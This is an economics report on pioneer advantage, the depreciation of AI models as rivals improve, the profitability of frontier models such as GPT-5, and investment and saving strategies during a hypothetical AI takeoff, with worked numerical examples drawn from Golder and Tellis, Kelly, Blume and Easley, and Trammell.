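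Golder and Tellis's *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Earlier research had mostly surveyed companies that still existed, which left out pioneers that failed and let successful latecomers describe themselves as the first. Golder and Tellis instead used accounts written at the time. According to Branding Strategy Insider's *5 Keys To Building Enduring Market Leaders*, they found that 47% of pioneers failed, the average pioneer had a market share of 10%, and pioneers still led in only 11% of categories.

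According to the Los Angeles Times (1996), the firms that Golder and Tellis call early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, rarely failed, and had almost three times the pioneers' market share. But a firm counts as an early leader only if it became the market leader while the market was still young. The group leaves out later entrants that failed to do this, so the comparison makes entering late look safer than it is.

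Whether a firm counts as a pioneer also depends on how the market is defined. Golder and Tellis class Xerox as a follower in copiers, but it could count as a pioneer in a narrower market. A lifetime failure rate is a poor measure of profit, since a brand that dominated for 40 years and then vanished counts as a failure.

The size of the pioneer's disadvantage seems to depend on how fast products improve. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* examines 36 product categories for vintage effects, the benefits later entrants get from newer technology. Pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where these effects were strong. They did better where customers cared about variety and worse where customers cared about quality. This is consistent with obsolescence, since a later product can more easily beat an early one on quality than make a familiar style unappealing.

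### Britain's early start

The economist Thorstein Veblen made a similar argument about a whole country in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915), where he wrote that Britain was paying a penalty for having industrialised first. British railways still used very small wagons, and their sidings and loading equipment suited nothing larger. Germany, which had industrialised later, could build to a newer design.

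In *Obsolescence and Technological Change in a Maturing Economy* (1955), Marvin Frankel argued that as an industry grows, its parts come to depend on one another, so a firm may be unable to replace one without replacing several. The cost of an improvement then includes the cost of changing the other parts to accommodate it.

Such connections can explain why an early starter keeps old equipment, but they do not by themselves make it poorer than a newcomer. Suppose an old railway costs $50 a year to run, while a new one costs $300 to build and $30 a year to run. At 10% interest, the newcomer pays $60 a year in total, so the owner of the old railway is better off keeping it. If the new design cost only $15 a year to run, the newcomer would pay $45. The owner of the old railway could then scrap it and build the new one too, and would be worse off than the newcomer only by the cost of clearing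 the site.

Early investors can face a real handicap when different people own the parts of a system. Charles Kindleberger pointed out in the 1960s that mining companies and coal merchants owned many of the British wagons, while the railways owned the track and sidings. If larger wagons save their owners $35 a year and the sidings cost the railway $200 to rebuild, the railway has no reason to rebuild them unless the wagon owners share the savings. A newcomer that builds and owns the whole system avoids this problem. The early investor's disadvantage then comes from the ownership arrangements that grew up around the first investment, which can be harder to change than the equipment.

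The wagons may not have been obsolete. In 1997 the economic historian Va Nee Van Vleck argued that they made sense because coal merchants wanted small loads delivered close to their customers, which saved on expensive road transport. Peter Scott disagreed in 2001, arguing that the system was inefficient and that fragmented ownership was to blame. This dispute over Britain's best-known example of supposedly obsolete equipment weakens the wider claim that an early start held back the economy.

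### How long an AI model stays ahead

Frontier AI models lose their lead much faster than railways or listed companies did. According to Epoch AI, the median time a model held the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 was about seven weeks. The best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the frontier by roughly four months. A developer with the best model could therefore expect a better one to appear within two months and a free equivalent soon after.

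A model can lose the lead to a better one from the same company, so losing it does not always hurt the developer. A narrow lead may also matter little to customers. The four-month lag is probably more important for revenue, since it measures how long users have to pay for something they can later run for the cost of the computing.

Followers may catch up so quickly partly because they avoid most of the research. Before the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, developers run many experiments, create training data and train models they never release. A follower that learns which ideas worked could skip the experiments that failed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of the spending this might save. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate for 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese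 developers, they compared spending the companies disclosed before listing their shares in January 2026 with estimates of what it cost to train their published models.

| Developer | Spending on computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Total spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
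| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

If OpenAI's figure is typical of a leader, a follower that could skip all the exploration would spend about a tenth as much on computing to train the same model. Neither Chinese company came close to that. For final runs of the same size, MiniMax's ratio would mean spending 42% as much as OpenAI, and Z.ai's 78%. Exploration took most of the money at all three companies, so either followers have to repeat much of it or these two were doing research of their own.

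MiniMax's higher share fits the idea of cheap imitation, as does Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to train on. But much of MiniMax's figure comes from a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost is very uncertain. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, although this is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai looks much like OpenAI in either case.

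Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Their figures also measure spending rather than the amount of computing, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Z.ai's disclosed spending leaves out the hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower still.

The same figures contain some good news for a leader, because about 90% of OpenAI's spending went on something other than the final training of models that would soon be out of date. What its staff learned from the experiments can also help with the next model, at least until a competitor learns it too. The theoretical case for building early depends partly on how much of this knowledge leaks out and how quickly, but spending shares do not measure this.

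### Did GPT-5 earn back its cost?

A model that leads for only a few weeks can still be a good investment if it earns enough during and after that time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that each model can be profitable even while the company loses money. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (Dubach, 2025) illustrates this with a model that costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million the following year. If the company trains a new model every year at ten times the cost of the last, it spends $1 billion on the second model in the year the first brings in $200 million, and so loses $800 million that year.

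| Year | Revenue from the last model | Training cost of the next | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 3 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Each model brings in twice what the company spent on it, but the company's losses keep growing for as long as it trains bigger models. Dubach objects that open models might catch up within months. If the first model's $200 million in revenue would have arrived evenly over a year and customers leave after four months, it brings in only $67 million, less than the $100 million spent on it.

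The cost of running the model is just as much of a problem. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in a passage of *Can AI companies become profitable?* quoted by the Hacker News user nl, estimate that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a gross margin of about 30% after the cost of the computing that served its users. Software companies typically have margins of 60% to 80%. At 30%, Amodei's $200 million of revenue leaves $60 million to pay for $100 million of training, and a model has to bring in more than three times its development cost to break even.

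By this standard GPT-5 probably did not pay for itself before GPT-5.2 succeeded it in December 2025. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, or about $3 billion every four months. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion that year (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). Even at that rate from the day GPT-5 came out, four months of revenue would have been about $6.7 billion. 30% of that is $2 billion, which is $1 billion less than the spending on computing alone, without researchers' salaries.

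At the same rate of earnings, OpenAI would have needed six months to recover the $3 billion. But if only the final training run counts as GPT-5's cost, at about a tenth of the total, recovering it took less than three weeks. The answer depends mostly on how much of the research counts as GPT-5's cost. Some of the $3 billion paid for work on later models, and GPT-5 also drew on research from before those four months. The user nl suggests spreading some of the cost over the whole GPT-5 series, which seems reasonable for anything the later versions reused. The estimates are also unsettled. In March 2026 Sevilla and his co-authors raised their estimate of the cost of running GPT-5 and lowered their estimate for sales and marketing.

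OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI suggests that market pressure made the company unwilling to take the extra time a larger training run would have needed.

### When a rival's progress is your depreciation

In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Yukun Zhang and Tianyang Zhang try to calculate how much value an AI model loses when others improve. They assume that customers compare models. If all developers charge the same price, each one's market share is proportional to its model's capability raised to the power θ, which the paper sets at 2.5. Four firms with equally capable models would each have 25% of the market. A firm whose model is 10% less capable than the other three would have 20%, and one whose model is half as capable would have less than 6%.

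From this the paper derives how fast a model loses value when its developer stops improving it:

loss per year = physical depreciation + δ₁ × growth of the frontier + δ₂ × gap behind the leader

δ₁ = 1 + θ × (1 − 1/N)

N is the number of firms, so δ₁ is just under 2.9 when there are four. If the frontier grows by 10% a year, a firm that doesn't improve its model loses nearly 30% of the model's value to obsolescence each year, even before it has fallen behind any particular rival. More competitors or pickier customers speed up the loss.

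The 30% is a calibration. Zhang and Zhang chose θ to represent customers who are very willing to switch but not completely so, and did not estimate it from customers' actual choices. Their simulation uses a δ₁ of 1.5 instead of 2.9, which gives a total loss of 23% when combined with 8% for physical depreciation. They report that a firm that stops investing in the simulation declines at 23% a year, and treat the match as confirmation of the theory, although they had put that number into the simulation themselves. They also report that the firm's market share falls from 25% to almost nothing in three years, whereas a decline of 23% a year would leave it with about 12.5%.

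In one simulation, four firms start with very different capabilities but invest in the same way, and the differences fade within about ten years, so a head start is worth little. In another, they start equal, and one of them permanently raises its ratio of investment to revenue by 50%. That firm takes nearly the whole market within five years, because each improvement it makes lowers the value of its rivals' models, which leaves them with less revenue to invest. In these simulations, fast obsolescence favors the firm that keeps investing the most over firms that invested early and stopped.

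That result assumes that the other three do not react. Zhang and Zhang estimate that those three could keep their shares by raising their research spending about 1.7-fold. Real competitors would presumably try to do so if they could afford it.

The model can also end with one winner when all firms invest alike. As in Sytsma's model of competing blocs, wider use improves the AI, here by supplying data. A small lead therefore grows if developers turn usage into data fast enough relative to the speed at which old data becomes useless. In the simulations, a firm that starts with 10% more data than the others ends up with a monopoly if the ratio of these two speeds is above about 1.5, and gradually loses its advantage if the ratio is lower. The paper's baseline is 1.2, but nobody knows the actual ratio for today's developers, so the model can't tell us which outcome to expect.

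### What a developer keeps

The leading developers' revenue has grown quickly even as their models have been replaced. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. By August 2026 it was above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, The Business Times, 2026). A model can be obsolete within months while the company that made it keeps its customers, its staff and what it has learned from its users. The company also keeps its data centres, where the next model can run on the same chips. Old chips have held their value much better than old models.

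Companies have not needed to be first to achieve this kind of growth. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, six years after OpenAI began. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above OpenAI's August figure by the end of July 2026, although Axios later reported that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Anthropic's founders brought years of experience from OpenAI, so some of what OpenAI's early investors had paid for left with them.

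You can't tell from a developer's revenue growth how much revenue it would keep if it stopped releasing better models. Suppose two developers both triple their revenue in a year. One keeps all its existing customers and adds new ones, while the other loses half its customers to better models and wins new ones with its next release. If both then stopped improving their models, and each lost the same share of customers as before, the first would keep all its revenue for another year and the second would lose half. The first developer has a lasting gain from its early investment, while the second has to invest in each new model to keep its position.

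The whole market was also growing, so a developer could lose share and still report record sales. Much of the money for new models came from outside investors. Dubach puts OpenAI's loss in a single quarter of 2025 at $11.5 billion, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. Unlike the first firm in the two-firm example, a company that spends more than it earns is not growing by reinvesting its profits. Its early success may have helped it raise the money, but so may investors' hopes for models it has not built yet, and we cannot separate these two effects using revenue figures.

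## Which strategies gain share in an AI takeoff

A developer that lives on outside money can keep growing whatever its models earn. A firm that has to grow out of its own income depends on two numbers:

growth of wealth = reinvestment rate × realised return

The realised return is what a firm's capital earns in a year after running costs, wear and obsolescence. If a firm reinvests everything but its capital is ageing fast and returns only 15%, it grows at 15% a year. A rival that earns 30% and pays out 40% of it grows at 0.6 × 30%, or 18%. If they start at the same size, after 20 years the rival is 1.8 times as large and holds 65% of their combined wealth. In the two-firm baseline, the firm that reinvested more gained share only because both firms earned the same return.

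A firm that pays out 40% of its income needs a return at least 1.67 times as high as a full reinvestor's to keep up. (The formula applies only to gains. A firm that pays out part of its income in good years still bears the whole of any loss.)

If buyers foresee obsolescence and competition sets rents to match, every firm earns the same return, and firms' growth differs only because their reinvestment rates do. Fast progress therefore puts heavy reinvestors at a disadvantage only if they also tend to buy at the wrong time. A firm could easily do that if it spends each year's profit on new machines as soon as the profit comes in, whatever the machines cost.

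A takeoff would also speed up selection. A firm growing at 18% a year takes 23 years to double its size relative to one growing at 15%. If both rates were ten times higher, this would take a little over two years.

### Whether high returns would last

In today's economy, a fast-growing saver eventually lowers its own return. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of a worker with two hands, who has little use for a third hammer. As capital piles up, its return therefore falls and wages rise. If AI and robots could do all the work, new machines would no longer need workers, and returns could stay high however much people saved. Small differences in saving could then compound for a very long time.

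Trammell concludes that almost everything would eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most, take roughly the right amount of risk, and bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. This implies that investors should start accumulating capital as early as possible, but it does not require them to buy today's machines early, since a firm can save in bonds instead.

Trammell expects large investors to keep earning higher returns than small ones, partly because they can buy into private firms, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If so, a rich firm that spends freely could outgrow a poor one that saves everything, without timing its purchases any better.

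It also matters whether owners spend a share of their income or of their wealth. American foundations typically have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. That is half of their income at a 10% return but a twentieth at a 100% return, in which case Trammell calls the requirement close to meaningless. The foundation still grows five percentage points a year more slowly than an investor who earns the same return and spends nothing. Selection for thrift therefore continues at the same pace, but its effect becomes small compared with that of differences in return.

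### Four ways to use the same money

Suppose four firms each start with $100 and have three years. Deposits pay 10% a year, compounded continuously. The committed firm spends everything on today's machines and deposits the rent they earn. The upgrader spends all its rent on the newest machines as soon as it receives it. The waiter keeps its money on deposit for a year and then behaves like the upgrader. The spender copies the waiter but pays out 40% of its earnings.

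How the strategies fare depends on the return on machines. In the first case, machines are fairly priced and earn 10%, the same as deposits. In the second, buyers underestimate progress, so machines lose 20% in the first year, earning 40 cents of rent per dollar but losing 60 cents to obsolescence. A shortage then raises their return to 50% a year. In the third, the shortage comes first and lasts only a year, after which machines earn 10%.

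| Firm | Fair pricing | Bad first year, then shortage | Shortage first, then fair pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | $135 | $143 | $179 |
| Upgrader | $135 | $223 | $201 |
| Waiter | $135 | $300 | $135 |
| Spender | $120 | $193 | $120 |

When the first year is bad, the spender finishes well ahead of the committed firm, even though the committed firm consumed nothing. The spender did well because it waited, so this result doesn't show that fast progress favours consumption. The waiter, which also waited but saved everything, finishes with $107 more than the spender, and it beats the spender in all three cases.

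The gain from waiting therefore goes to firms that stay liquid and invest at the right time. It gives no advantage to consumption, and whether waiting helps at all depends on when the shortage comes. In the last column, the firm that kept its money on deposit for a year ended up with a third less than the firm that upgraded. A firm that kept its money in the bank throughout would have had $135 in every case.

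The committed firm does badly in the middle column partly because it put none of its rent into new machines. Its existing machines had lost 45% of their value by the end of the first year, so it had only $55 of machines when the shortage began. The upgrader lost slightly more in the first year but still had all its wealth in machines when returns recovered.

Some people may have another reason to hold wealth when a takeoff begins. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that households that are richer when transformative AI is invented will control more AI labour. A parameter λ sets how strongly wealth counts. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount, and if it is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more. The paper suggests that λ may well be greater than 1. If λ is an exponent on wealth, a value of 2 would give that household 21%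 more.

If wealth bought a place in the queue as well as machines, which is an assumption, saving before a takeoff would be more valuable. Last year's chips would count toward that wealth at their current price, which could be very low if the new AI ran best on different chips.

### Someone has to own the machines

One firm can avoid owning the current vintage of machines by putting its money in the bank, but firms cannot all do this at once. Suppose an economy consists of 100 firms with $100 each, and its only real assets are $10,000 of machines. If 60 firms want deposits, the other 40 have to own all the machines, using $4,000 of their own money and $6,000 in effect borrowed from the 60.

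The owners now bear everyone's risk. If machines return 50% in a year, the owners gain $5,000, pay $600 in interest and more than double their wealth. If machines lose 20%, the owners lose $2,000 and still owe the $600, which together take 65% of their wealth.

Depositors are safe only as long as the owners can pay them. If a breakthrough halves the value of the machines, the owners have $5,000 of assets and $6,000 of debt. They go bankrupt, and the depositors get back at most 83 cents on the dollar. A firm that deposited its money to stay out of the market therefore still bears part of the loss on the old machines.

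Government bonds don't remove this limit. In an economy where nearly all income comes from capital, the taxes that pay the interest must come mostly from the owners of capital. And as more firms want safe claims, borrowers can offer lower interest rates, until some firms prefer to own machines.

The 60 firms may also be unable to buy all the machines they want at the same time. If they all try to buy in the same month, they have $6,000 to spend, but they can buy only what factories are making or what the 40 owners will sell. If that comes to $2,000 at normal prices, the price would triple, and the firms would lose much of what they had gained by waiting. Liquid wealth is almost as good as the option to buy later for a single small firm, but not for most of an economy at once, because the machines may not exist yet.

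### The danger of committing everything

The four firms each faced one surprise. When surprises repeat, the strategy with the highest average return can still lose nearly all its wealth. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, showed this for a gambler who gets a tip before each event and bets at even money. If the tip is right 60% of the time, betting everything multiplies the gambler's money by 1.2 on average, but the first wrong tip leaves the gambler with nothing. Kelly's gambler instead bets the fixed fraction that gives the highest long-run growth rate. At even money, that fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Here it is 20%, and the money grows by about 2% a bet. Kelly showed that, with probability one, this gambler eventually gets ahead of anyone who always bets a different fraction, and stays ahead.

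New AI equipment might be a gamble of this kind. Suppose that in each period capital multiplies by 2.5 if demand booms and by 0.2 if a better technology appears, with equal chances. On average that is a gain of 35%. A firm that commits everything has an expected growth rate, in logs, of

½ ln 2.5 + ½ ln 0.2 = −0.35

per period. One good period and one bad one together halve its wealth, because 2.5 × 0.2 is 0.5. After five of each, the firm has a thirty-second of what it started with.

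A firm that commits a fraction f and keeps the rest in cash grows at

½ ln(1 + 1.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.8f)

which is highest when f is 29%, at about 0.05. One good period and one bad one now raise its wealth by 10%. Above 58%, the growth rate turns negative.

After ten periods of full commitment, the firm's expected wealth is still 20 times the starting amount, but nearly half of that comes from the one case in 1,024 in which every period is good. The firm has only a 17% chance of ending with more than it started with. A firm far behind the leaders might accept those odds. Trammell advises people who are not among the richest to take unusually high risks, arguing that they will probably go bust but have no other hope of catching up.

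Kelly's result applies only to gamblers who can reinvest their winnings. Kelly gives the contrasting example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar each week on whatever has the highest expected payoff, because losing it doesn't reduce what he can bet the next week. Investors who fund a new AI developer each year from a fixed annual budget are in much the same position. They may reasonably want each developer to commit everything to the strategy with the highest expected payoff, even though most of the developers will fail.

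### Spreading the risk

The result also depends on the size of the shock, and caution matters most when a single advance can destroy most of what a firm owns. If capital were multiplied by 1.6 or 0.7 instead of 2.5 or 0.2, the best fraction to commit would be 83%, and a firm that committed everything would grow almost as fast.

Firms can reduce the risk by buying several technologies. For example, a firm could commit all its money but divide it equally among technologies that boom or fail independently, rebalancing every period.

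| Independent technologies | Growth per period with everything committed |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.35 |
| 2 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.20 |

A firm that commits all its cash across three technologies grows twice as fast as one that makes the best cautious bet on a single technology. With five or more technologies, holding back cash slows the firm's growth, so full commitment is the best strategy.

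Spreading purchases over time also helps, though less. Suppose a firm divides its wealth into three parts, invests one part in each of three successive periods, and keeps the proceeds in cash. Its final wealth is the average of three independent results, so its total growth is 0.11, or just under 0.04 per period. That is almost three-quarters of the growth rate of a firm that always commits 29%, and the firm doesn't need to know the odds to achieve it.

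These calculations assume that one technology can fail while the others thrive. In a takeoff, a single breakthrough might make five kinds of chip obsolete together. A firm that owned all five would then have the same growth rate as a firm that owned only one, −0.35. Buying old and new vintages of the same chip offers even less protection against a technology that replaces both.

### Forecasts and patience

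Kelly's gambler takes the odds as given, but investors' purchases affect asset prices. Blume and Easley (1992) extend Kelly's rule to such a market, where the winning trader saves the most and invests according to the true odds. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives a simple version that also shows what happens when one trader forecasts better and another saves more.

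Suppose there is a 50% chance of a breakthrough each year, and two AI-run firms can buy two claims, one that pays out if the breakthrough comes and one that pays out if it doesn't. An accurate firm divides its money equally between the claims, while an overoptimistic firm puts 80% on the breakthrough. Each claim's price depends on how much money goes into it, so if the firms are equally wealthy, the prices imply a 65% chance of a breakthrough.

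In a year with a breakthrough, the accurate firm's wealth relative to the other's multiplies by 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625. In a year without one, it multiplies by 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5. Over one year of each, the ratio rises by 56%, equivalent to 25% a year. Prices move towards the accurate firm's forecast as it gets richer. If neither firm knew the true odds, the one with the closer forecast would gain wealth relative to the other, and prices would stay wrong.

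Accuracy and thrift can substitute for each other. If the accurate firm consumed 20% of its wealth every year and the excited firm consumed nothing, the two would grow at the same rate. Blume and Easley combine the two traits in a survival index, which adds a measure of patience and subtracts a measure of forecasting error. In their basic model, traders whose index is below the highest disappear, so the survivor can be an exceptionally patient trader with mediocre forecasts.

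This selection can take longer than a takeoff lasts. If the accurate firm gains on its rival by an average of 25% a year, it needs almost ten years to go from half of the wealth to 90%. After two years, it still has a one-in-four chance of being behind, which is the chance of a breakthrough in both years. Luck could therefore matter more than judgement in determining who gets rich during a short takeoff.

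The basic index assumes a limit on how much people can consume in total. If the economy grows without limit, as it might in a takeoff, investors' preference for steady consumption also matters. An investor who expects to be much richer next year, and who cares little about an extra dollar once rich, will want to spend more now.

Blume and Easley add a term to the survival index that is proportional to the economy's growth rate. Suppose two investors are equally patient and equally accurate, but doubling consumption halves the value of another dollar for the first and cuts it to a quarter for the second. The first investor's survival index is then higher by the growth rate, which is 3 percentage points when growth is 3% a year and 30 points when it is 30%. Explosive growth would therefore select more strongly for agents that don't spend in anticipation of it.

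Trammell notes that it may be much easier to get AI agents to commit to a policy than to get humans to. An agent that could bind itself never to consume would have a great advantage in a long contest. It could still choose which machines to buy and when.

### When paying for help beats full reinvestment

Using some resources to help humans can raise an AI lineage's growth. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models lineages of AI systems whose copies share weights and a behavioural tendency. In a normal training cycle, a copy can put all its resources into making more copies or use some of them to provide a service to humans. Occasionally a failure hits the whole lineage, and humans then restore copies, favouring those that have helped them.

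Suppose each copy leaves two successors in a normal cycle, a failure occurs in one cycle out of ten, and helping humans uses 20% of a copy's resources. After a failure, an unhelpful copy leaves 0.1 successors on average and a helpful one leaves 1.1. A lineage in which no copy helps humans has a log growth rate of 0.39 per cycle. By Lo and Zhao's formula, a lineage grows fastest when 41% of its copies help. That lineage uses 8% of its resources on helping in normal cycles and reinvests the rest, and its growth rate is 0.48. After ten cycles, it is typically 2.4 times as large as the lineage in which no copy helps.

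The 8% is like an insurance premium, worthwhile only because it secures help after a failure. If humans restored all copies alike, the helpful ones would give up the 8% and gain nothing in return. In the example, helping also stops being worthwhile once a lineage can leave more than about 0.56 successors per copy after a failure by restoring itself.

The copies also have to choose separately. Lo and Zhao find that mixing would lose its benefit if a whole lineage either helped or didn't in any given cycle, for the same reason that five technologies are no safer than one if they all fail together.

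### How long to commit when progress accelerates

The original waiting rule assumes that capability per dollar grows at a constant rate. In a takeoff that rate would rise, and whether this makes waiting more attractive depends on how the acceleration happens. Sevilla and colleagues solved the deadline problem for constant growth. The calculation below, which is original to this report, extends it to accelerating progress.

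Suppose capability per dollar follows the self-accelerating growth rule used for the leader and the follower. It is then proportional to

(t* − t)^(−1/β)

where t* is the date at which the formula would reach infinity, and a higher β means stronger feedback. A buyer who starts at S and must finish by T, some time before t*, does work proportional to

(T − S) × (t* − S)^(−1/β)

Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

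T − S = β(t* − S)

The growth rate at date S is 1 ÷ [β(t* − S)], so this is the old rule with the growth rate on the day of purchase: start when the time left equals 1/g. But 1/g now shrinks while the buyer waits. For β below 1, solving for the length of the run gives

T − S = [β ÷ (1 − β)] × (t* − T)

If that is longer than the time available, the buyer should start at once. For β of 1 or more, waiting never helps, because 1/g is at least as long as the time to t*, and the deadline comes before t*.

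Take a t* ten years away and a deadline in eight years.

| β | Growth rate now | 1/g now | Best run | Work done, compared with starting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 2.5 years | 8 months | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5 years | 2 years | 1.56 times |
| 0.75 | 13% | 7.5 years | 6 years | 1.01 times |
| 1 | 10% | 10 years | 8 years | Same |

For a given t*, stronger feedback makes waiting less useful because a higher β concentrates the improvement closer to t*. If t* is ten years away and β is 1, capability takes five years to double. A buyer who waits that long gets machines twice as good but has three years left to run them instead of eight, and so loses by waiting. When β is 0.25, the same wait makes the machines 16 times as good, which more than makes up for the lost years.

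A buyer with a β of 0.5 who used today's growth rate would start in year 3, with five years left, and achieve about four-fifths of the maximum. If the buyer checked the rate again in year 3, they would see that 1/g had fallen to three and a half years and know to keep waiting.

The result for a β of 1 or more depends on the assumption that growth approaches infinity at a fixed date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord points out that growth can be faster than exponential without doing so. If g starts at 20% and doubles every two years, for example, capability accelerates for ever but remains finite at every date. With the same eight-year deadline, the best run then lasts only about four months. Rapid acceleration can therefore favour either starting now or waiting nearly to the end, and the two cases may look alike early on.

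Current measurements don't settle which case applies. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that feedback in AI research is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that improvements can begin to amplify one another before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without such amplification. An investor who extrapolated from the last few years could be wrong in either direction. This uncertainty is a reason to avoid long commitments, even where the formula would recommend them at a high β.

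The calculation applies to a buyer whose purchases don't affect progress. A developer whose work advances the frontier has another reason to build early, at least until rivals copy what it learns.

### Assets that take years to build

Liquid wealth is useful only if its owner can turn it into productive capital in time. Software can spread in days, but adding computing capacity requires chip factories and electricity for data centres. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* finds that developers could get much more power than existing American plans provide by paying for new power stations, but would have to plan three to five years ahead. Advanced chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory also limit how quickly chip production can expand.

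Suppose a power station takes four years to build and a takeoff lasts three. A firm that waits for proof that the takeoff has begun before it starts building will get its electricity at least a year after the takeoff ends. To use the station during the takeoff, the firm has to start building more than a year before the takeoff begins, however much money it has.

Power stations also improve slowly, so a buyer gains little by waiting. If the cost of generating capacity falls at a rate g of 1% a year, 1/g is 100 years. A buyer gains much more by waiting for chips that improve at 30% a year. A firm with $100 to divide equally between power and chips should order the power station at once and buy the chips when it is nearly finished. Chips bought four years early would lose 70% of their value before they could be used. The same $50, spent just before the opening, buys 3.3 times as much computing,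 or nearly five times as much if it has earned 10% interest a year.

So the same firm can invest early in one asset and late in another. That is a better strategy than any of the four in the table, which don't distinguish between assets. But the building might not suit the chips available four years later, as owners of older data halls have already found. Contracting for land and power first and leaving the detailed design until later would reduce that risk.

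Slow assets can also restrain the takeoff. *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates improvements in AI software, chip technology and chip production, and increasing chip production requires building things. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) describes a financial limit. If lenders limit how much a firm can borrow relative to its capital, and borrowing always costs something, the firm's capital can grow at most exponentially. Capability might then accelerate while the money available to buy it does not. A saver could still compound at a high rate, but that rate could not rise without limit.

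### When progress stops

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that, once AI can fully automate AI research, software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching effective limits. Effective computing for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that pace these gains would take 6 to 16 years. If research went ten times faster, they would take 7 to 19 months. Many investors might then not work out what to do before the period in which timing matters most is over.

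Once the frontier stops moving, g is zero and 1/g is infinite. A later buyer gets the same machine at the same price, so waiting a year just loses a year's income. The last vintage never becomes obsolete, though it still wears out.

If obsolescence ended unexpectedly, anyone who already owned machines would do very well. Suppose that g had been 30%, wear 5% and interest 10%, so that machines rented for 45 cents a year per dollar of their price. Without obsolescence, owners would earn 40% a year after wear. New investors would add machines until the rent fell to 15 cents, which would require three times the capacity if total spending on rent stayed the same. If capacity could grow by 30% a year, that would take almost four years. A firm that kept its money in deposits because it still expected a better machine would at first lose 30 percentage points of return a year.

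After that, returns converge, and who gains share depends on the reinvestment rate. In the table of four firms, a well-timed year of waiting left the waiter 1.35 times as rich as the upgrader. If both then earned a 10% return, and the waiter began to pay out 40% of its income while the upgrader reinvested everything, the upgrader would catch up in seven and a half years. At a 50% return, it would catch up in 18 months.

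Even ordinary accumulation may eventually stop determining who gains share. Owners of land and other natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income today. Trammell presumes that their share would rise to 100% as technology reached its limits and machines filled the available space. Extra machines would then add almost nothing to income, and a saver could gain share only by buying resources from someone willing to sell them.
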